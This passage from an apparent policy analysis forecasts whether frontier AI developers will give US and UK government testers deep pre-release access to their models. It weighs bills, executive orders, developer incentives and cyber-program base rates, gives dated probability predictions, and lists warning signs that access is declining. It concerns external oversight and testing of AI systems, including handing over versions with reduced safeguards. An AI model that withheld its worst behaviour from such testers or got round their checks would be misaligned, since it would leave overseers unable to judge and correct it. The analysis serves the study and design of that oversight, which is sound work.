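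Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most direct form of compulsion, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on December 3, so developers have had little time to respond.

The SAFE AI Act would probably give officials the deepest access of the three, since evaluators inside a company could watch a model develop instead of waiting for a finished version. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and were still asking for comments on the details. The bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer.

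In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three proposals in the table would leave stricter state laws in place. Developers may prefer one federal rule to many state ones, so a law that compels testing could still offer them something they want.

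A mandatory test can be shallow too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. Developers could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that an overstretched CAISI hadn't finished evaluating.

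### Developers that ask for rules

Some developers have asked for regulation, which would be odd if they took part mainly to avoid it. On the day of the Fable order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for evaluators inside the labs. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, two to three times as long as the review in the executive order. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

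A company can sincerely want a rule it wouldn't follow alone, since waiting hurts it less when its competitors have to wait too. A mandatory test would therefore remove one of the main reasons to limit access. It would also spare developers the uncertainty of negotiating each launch separately.

Developers' proposals are a better guide to what they would accept than their general statements. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's essay came out a month later and went further. Support for mandatory testing should raise a forecast of access a little, but a company's behavior when its own launch is at stake is better evidence.

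### When signing brings a legal benefit

The European Union has tried a different approach. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI whether or not they sign its code of practice, but those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, which gives them more legal certainty and less paperwork. The code doesn't require developers to give a government each model before release, so it only provides evidence about their willingness to sign.

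When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia wasn't on the list. For the same eight companies used to score agreements with CAISI:

- Signed at least one chapter of the EU code: 6 ÷ 8 = 75%
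- Signed an agreement with CAISI: 5 ÷ 8 = 63%

Amazon accounts for the whole difference, and one company is too few to show that the legal benefit caused it, especially since the two documents ask for different things. Meta did not sign, even though signing would have made it easier to show compliance with duties it would have had either way, so an American scheme with similar benefits might not persuade the most reluctant developer. xAI's partial signature suggests that when a scheme comes in separate parts, some developers will accept only the parts they like.

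### Free cooperation or compulsion in all but name?

The White House maintains that developers are free to choose. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light" to launch GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The executive order's clause against mandatory licensing supports this position.

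Critics think the order's wording matters less than what officials do. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, has argued that the country now has an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Some of the administration's language supports the critics. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). After lifting the controls on Fable, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

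The order of events suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI gave access largely by choice. On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety-test results. Anthropic still let American and British officials test Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, four months after the requirement ended and more than a year before the Fable controls. OpenAI had also begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before those controls, according to Axios' source.

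OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked, and told its staff that this wasn't its preferred approach. It could legally have refused, but it was deciding two weeks after Commerce had forced its closest competitor, Anthropic, to take down Fable, a flagship model. So both explanations are partly right. The leading developers let officials test models before they had much to fear, but since June 2026 they have had less freedom over when and to whom they release their models.

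It is harder to say why Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, because they did so before the executive order and the Fable controls but when political pressure was already growing. Meta offers a better test. If it launches a highly capable closed model without giving officials access and faces no consequences, participation is voluntary in practice. But if the Commerce Department sends it a letter within days, other developers will probably conclude that they are expected to take part.

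Access that developers give under pressure may not last if the pressure ends, which could happen if a court limited the use of export controls or a new administration lost interest in testing. Developers that gave access by choice would probably continue even then. Over the next year, though, the pressure is likely to remain, and it should raise the chance that a signatory supplies at least one major model before release from 85% back to about 90%.

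This pressure should also raise the estimate for deep access, because the two developers that faced the most of it both offered more than a model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions during the testing of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised staff and computing power. Because promises don't guarantee access and nothing comparable is public about the other three signatories, an increase of only about five percentage points, from 35%–45% to 40%–50%, seems reasonable. The increase applies only to American testers, since the same pressure has made it harder for UK AISI to see new models before release.

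## Making the forecast and testing changes to the terms

The estimates so far answer slightly different questions: whether a developer signs, whether it supplies at least one model in a year, and how deep testers' access is to a model they receive. To combine them into a forecast that events can prove wrong, a forecaster first has to word the questions so that people who disagree about AI policy would still agree on the answers.

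### Questions that events can settle

"Will Anthropic cooperate with government testing in 2027?" is too vague to score. A better version is "Will Anthropic give CAISI access to every flagship model it releases in 2027, before the release?" It still needs some definitions:

- A flagship is a model that the developer presents at launch as its most capable so far.
- Release is the first day that any outside customer can use the model, including a trusted partner.
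- Access means that government staff can run the model themselves. A briefing doesn't count.
- Evidence can be a system card, a statement from the company or the agency, or news reports that cite people with direct knowledge. If there is none by March 31, 2028, the answer is "unconfirmed", not "no".

The question also has to name the agency. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that CAISI has no role in the June executive order, so a developer could give a model to the NSA under that order without CAISI seeing it. Each question should cover successors, because names change. Stan lists SpaceX among the companies in the September accord, where earlier accounts listed xAI.

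Depth is the hardest part to define. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. At the lowest level of access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At the middle level, they also get a limited view of its internals and substantial information about it. At the highest level, they can examine the model fully and retrain it.

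Here, access is deep if testers have at least ten working days before release, a version with reduced safeguards, and the developer's own test results. That is more than the lowest level of access but less than the middle one, which requires some view of the model's internals. A stricter definition would lower every estimate of depth given below.

### From base rates to a forecast

The cyber programs provide a starting estimate, with closed programs weighted more heavily than open ones. The developers' own record should then outweigh it, because a developer's past launches are more like its next launch than anything a utility did. One simple way to do this is to treat the cyber estimate as if it were worth two observations:

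forecast = (2 × cyber estimate + successes) ÷ (2 + number of observations)

The two is a judgment. With more than two observations of developers, their record counts for more than the cyber programs do.

The forecast starts with the chance that a developer with an agreement keeps it for another year. AIS shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 105 in 2024, a net loss of about 23% a year, which gives a yearly retention rate of about 77%. CRISP's coverage grew, so the forecast assumes a rate of 100% for it. None of the five developers is known to have withdrawn in a combined 6.25 years under agreements.

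- Equal weights: (100% + 77%) ÷ 2 = about 88%
- More weight on the closed program: (1 × 100% + 1/8 × 77%) ÷ (1 + 1/8) = 97%
- With the developers' record: (2 × 0.97 + 6.25) ÷ (2 + 6.25) = 99%

A forecast of 95% is more reasonable than 99% because the government could let the scheme lapse even if every developer wanted to stay. It has already renamed CAISI, replaced its director and renegotiated its agreements.

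The next estimate is the chance that a developer with an agreement supplies a particular flagship before release. Members of CRISP contribute automatically, and 3.6% of AIS participants contributed in 2018. American testers are confirmed to have examined three of eight models from 2026 before release. Whether they examined the other five is unknown, but nobody has reported a refusal, and an administration official told Politico that the policy was to test every new frontier model before release. Suppose developers supplied four of those five before release.

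- Equal weights: (100% + 3.6%) ÷ 2 = 52%
- More weight on the closed program: (1 × 100% + 1/8 × 3.6%) ÷ (1 + 1/8) = 89%
- With the developers' record: (2 × 0.89 + 7) ÷ (2 + 8) = 88%
- The same, if none of the five reached testers: (2 × 0.89 + 3) ÷ (2 + 8) = 48%

The last two results differ by 40 percentage points entirely because of missing information. The higher one is more plausible, but it should come down to about 85%, because reporters mostly wrote about these eight models after the developer had some contact with a government. The earlier estimate of 90% is higher because it was for supplying at least one model in a year.

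The estimate for depth depends mainly on what developers have done, because no closed cyber program has published a usable count. The average for all five signatories is 40% to 50%, but they probably differ widely. OpenAI let officials preview GPT-5.6 for a month, and Anthropic has promised testers staff and computing power, so 60% seems reasonable for each. Google DeepMind gets 45%, and Microsoft and xAI, about which almost nothing is public, get 30% each, which makes the average 45%. Even 60% may be too high, because a developer with a long record of cooperation can still give testers very little time. UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

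### One launch, worked through

Take a developer with a record like OpenAI's or Anthropic's and one flagship launch in 2027:

0.95 (still signed up) × 0.85 (supplies the model) × 0.60 (gives deep access) = 0.48

In 95 of 100 such launches, the developer would still have an agreement. It would supply the model before release in about 81 of those, and testers would get deep access in 48.

Each later figure has to be conditional on the earlier ones. The 0.60 is the share of supplied models that come with deep access. Using the share of all launches, 0.48, instead would count the earlier losses twice and give 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.48 = 0.39. It would also be a mistake to treat the steps as independent, since a single dispute with the Commerce Department could lead a developer to leave the scheme, withhold a model and keep its safeguards on. Conditional figures allow for this because the estimate for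 deep access excludes launches where the dispute had already ended the agreement.

If one figure is 20 points too high, the result depends on which one it is:

| Figure that is wrong | Corrected calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60 | 48% |
| Still signed up | 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.60 | 38% |
| Supplies the model | 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.60 | 37% |
| Gives deep access | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.40 | 32% |

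A 20-point change in depth affects the forecast most, because 20 points is a third of 60% but only about a fifth of 95%. The depth figure also has the least evidence behind it, so a forecaster with more time should first find out how long testers had each model.

A developer is less likely to supply every flagship than to supply any one of them. If it releases three in a year and decides about each separately, the chance that it supplies all three is 0.85³, or 61%. If it makes a single decision for the whole year, the chance is 85%. The true figure is probably about halfway between, at 73%. Multiplying that by the 95% chance that the agreement survives gives about 70%.

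### Ranges for different developers

The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, and it also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as companies developing frontier models. The ranges below are for a flagship model launched in 2027 and cover only American testers. For developers without an agreement, the first column shows the chance that they will have one by the end of the year.

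| Developers | Signed up | Supplies the model, if signed up | Deep access, if supplied | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 93–97% | 80–90% | 45–60% | 33–52% |
| Microsoft, xAI | 85–95% | 65–80% | 25–40% | 14–30% |
| Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | 25–50% | 60–75% | 25–40% | 4–15% |
| Smaller American open-weight developers | 10–25% | 40–60% | 20–35% | 1–5% |
| Foreign developers | 1–10% | 40–60% | 20–35% | 2% or less |

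Some evidence supports the first two rows. The third row starts from the pace of signing so far. In August 2024, six of the eight large American developers had no agreement, and three of those six have signed in the 27 months since. At that pace, a developer without an agreement has about a 28% chance of signing by the end of 2027. Meta's chance should be higher, perhaps 50%, because it was negotiating in June and said it hoped to sign soon. But more than five months have passed without an announcement, and Meta refused to sign the European code.

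The last two rows are mostly guesses. The August framework seems to leave out open-weight models, and Nolan reports that the ones US officials worry about most come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These Chinese companies have little reason to give the American government an unreleased model. So even if every American developer took part fully, some of the world's strongest models would go untested until their release.

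The odds of access for UK AISI need a separate estimate, and they have improved since September. The Trump administration has withdrawn its request that developers not share new models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Leading developers routinely gave UK AISI models before the dispute, so it has perhaps a 70% chance of receiving a given OpenAI or Anthropic flagship in time. The figure is lower than for American testers because the administration could reverse its position again, and a British test might have to fit into the time left by American testing.

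### Predictions with dates

These probabilities are as of early December 2026:

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six companies in the September accord publicly confirm that they have hired an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | 40% |
| UK AISI tests at least one OpenAI or Anthropic flagship before release, and a public source confirms it | June 30, 2027 | 80% |
| Meta has an announced agreement with CAISI | December 31, 2027 | 50% |
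| All five current agreements with CAISI remain in force | December 31, 2027 | 85% |
| Anthropic gives CAISI every flagship before release | December 31, 2027 | 70% |
| Public sources confirm this for every Anthropic flagship | March 31, 2028 | 35% |
| A developer or CAISI publishes the length of a CAISI pre-release test | December 31, 2027 | 40% |
| The White House publishes the full August framework | December 31, 2027 | 15% |
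| Congress enacts a law requiring pre-release government access | December 31, 2027 | 10% |

The two Anthropic predictions differ because developers don't always publicize government tests. Anyone betting on the public record should use the lower figure.

The auditor prediction starts from the average score of 71% that the accord's signatories received on their 2023 promises. If each of the six companies had a 71% chance of hiring an auditor and acted independently, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.71⁶, or 13%. They won't act independently, because the White House has published their deadlines and will probably press companies that fall behind, but a company could also hire an auditor without announcing it.

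The government seems unlikely to publish the framework because officials have already refused a formal request for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the public-records law and reached an agreement with the government in September. A court could still order the office to release them.

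The figure for a law is low because Congress acted slowly on cyber reporting and the current bills are new. The White House task force on AI began a 120-day review on October 15, 2026, which ends around February 12, 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026). The White House is considering whether to give the September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a law based on the accord wouldn't count here, because the accord doesn't require access to unreleased models.

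A prediction's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Nine predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, so the estimate for every launch is worth scoring too.

### Changing one term at a time

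Each row below changes one term of the scheme and keeps everything else as in the worked example. The evidence gives some idea of each effect's direction, but all the sizes are guesses.

| Term changed | Still signed up | Supplies the model | Deep access | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Published rules | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 51% |
| Statutory protection for test results | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 52% |
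| Useful findings only for participants | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 55% |
| Equal treatment of rivals | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 55% |
| A fixed 14-day window | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 58% |

Publishing the rules would do little for the leading developers, which already know them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Smaller developers would benefit more, since they could then judge whether taking part was worthwhile. Publishing what testers received after each launch would probably have a larger effect than publishing the rules, because rivals could see who had given only shallow access. If that raised the figure for depth from 0.62 to 0.68, the forecast would rise from 51% to 56%.

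A statute would mainly affect what developers tell testers. AIS had strong legal protections but few contributors, so the cyber record gives little reason to expect a larger effect. The five-point gain only reverses the earlier deduction for missing protections. The law would have to be narrow, protecting developers when they share information with testers but not when they release a model. In its comments on one developer's proposed rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that developers with blanket immunity for severe harm would have little to lose by ignoring their other duties.

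The vulnerability pilot and CRISP both suggest that companies open their systems when doing so teaches them something useful about those systems. But AI developers already get this benefit. OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes, reposted as *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes quick feedback between its technical teams and the testers. To increase access, officials would have to offer something that developers don't get now, such as attack methods that worked on other companies' models, with the names removed. They could give the most detailed findings to developers that provide the deepest access. There is a limit to how exclusive this benefit can be, because officials couldn't reasonably hide an urgent danger from a company that had stayed out when its customers would suffer.

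Equal treatment addresses developers' fear of having to wait while a rival launches. The government recently forced Anthropic to take Fable offline but only asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. Promising every participant the same review period and security rules would make such favoritism harder. The estimated gain is modest because the promise wouldn't bind developers outside the scheme.

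Developers care about the length of the review. When the final order cut the maximum from 90 days to 30, Politico called it the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But a shorter window helps testers only if it is fixed. If every developer had to provide 14 days, testers would be guaranteed about ten working days, more than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 14 days were only a maximum, a developer would have to give testers all of it to meet the ten-day standard, and many wouldn't. The figures might then be 0.88 for supplying the model and 0.50 for depth, giving 42%, which is worse than making no change.

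The fixed window also comes out best partly because a 14-day review can count as deep access under the definition used here. It could not if the definition required 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations let testers design their own methods, fix problems and repeat tests, so the extra participation comes with somewhat less thorough testing.

A scheme with all the changes would probably reach 65% to 70%. Adding up the five gains gives a higher figure, about 77%, because it ignores that several of the changes would persuade the same developer for the same reason.

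An experiment that assigned the fixed window to some launches at random would need too many launches to replace these guesses. Detecting a rise from 48% to 58% by the usual statistical standards would take about 390 launches under each version of the terms, and the leading developers together release perhaps ten or fifteen flagships a year. The number of days testers get is a more practical measure, because it can change noticeably from one launch to the next, while a yes-or-no measure of deep access may not change at all.

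### Early signs of decline

AIS lost almost all of its volume in 2022 while its membership barely changed. A model-access scheme could fail in the same way, with every agreement still in force, so officials should record more than who has signed.

| Sign | What to record | Warning level | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later handover | Working days from the model's arrival to its planned release | Falls by half over two launches | A rival's surprise launch |
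| Fewer testing days | Days on which testers could run the model | Fewer than five | Too few testers |
| Safeguards left on | Whether a version with reduced safeguards arrived | Missing after the developer supplied one before | Poor security at the testing site |
| Findings ignored | Share of serious findings that the developer fixed or answered before launch | Below half | Testers reported them too late |
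| Silent system cards | Whether the card names the government tester and gives dates | Two silent cards in a row | A classified test |

The warning levels are judgments, but comparing the rows can help identify the cause of a decline. If models keep arriving on time but testing days still fall, the bottleneck is probably in the government. If handovers get later only when a rival is about to launch, the developer is under competitive pressure and may return to earlier handovers afterwards. Whether a developer still provides models with reduced safeguards is a particularly good indicator, because one that used to remove them knows how to and must have a non-technical reason for stopping.

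Outsiders can reliably see only the system cards, which are also the hardest sign to interpret because a developer may leave a government test out of its card at officials' request. CAISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing each year how many flagship models were released, how many models it received before release, and the median number of days spent on testing, without naming any company.

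Officials shouldn't treat incident reports as a substitute for access. The White House task force is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, and its leaders have said they won't tolerate "delayed notification". That should help officials respond to incidents, but a developer could report every incident within an hour and still give testers a heavily filtered model three days before launch.

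### When to seek mandatory access

A mandate isn't automatically better than a voluntary scheme with gaps. Suppose a law requires developers to hand over each flagship but doesn't specify how. Almost all of them comply, so 99% of models arrive. Their lawyers now decide what to provide, and the staff who used to help testers informally become more cautious, so only 45% of those models come with deep access:

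- Mandate without standards for depth: 0.99 × 0.45 = 45%
- Voluntary scheme in the worked example: 48%
- Mandate that requires ten working days, reduced safeguards and internal test results: 0.99 × 0.80 = 79%

The figures for the mandates are invented, but they illustrate the comparison an official has to make. A vague law might achieve nothing, while a precise one could achieve much more than the voluntary scheme does now. But a precise law would also give officials power over the release of very valuable products, which they might use to favor a friendly company. It would also need enough testers to do the work on time. The government may be able to provide them because the industry is so small. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new network of private assessors.

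Given those drawbacks, an official should wait for clear evidence of failure before asking Congress to compel access. Two results would provide it. The more serious is that one of the three leading developers chooses to release its most capable model without letting American testers examine it. One case should be enough, because no other company can supply that model. A refusal by a developer well behind the frontier would matter much less.

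The other result is that testers get deep access to fewer than a third of the leading developers' flagships for two half-years in a row, even after the government has offered a fixed window and better security. One such half-year wouldn't be convincing, because with five launches in six months and a true rate of 48%, there is a 21% chance that testers get deep access to at most one. The chance of this happening twice in a row is about 5%. If the true rate had fallen to 20%, the same test would detect the drop within a year only 54% of the time, so officials should also watch the early signs. These calculations treat the launches as independent, which slightly understates the chance of a false alarm.

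A fall in the number of signatories shouldn't be enough by itself to justify a law. Neither should shallow access if the government caused it by having too few testers or a poorly protected site, because a law wouldn't fix either problem.

The main difficulty with waiting until the voluntary scheme fails to draft a duty is the delay. Mandatory cyber reporting was slow to start, and a similar delay here could leave the government without access for many generations of models. Congress could instead pass the duty now, to take effect only if an independent auditor finds that one of the two conditions has been met. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep giving deep access. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that labs were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026), which suggests that such a threat can work.

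The administration considered making the review mandatory in an early, unsigned draft of the June order, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. An order would be quicker than a statute, but a statute would be harder to undo, and it could both protect developers from lawsuits and limit what the government does. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Those limits would also matter to developers, since a company is more likely to show officials a model's worst behavior if it can challenge what they do with the results.
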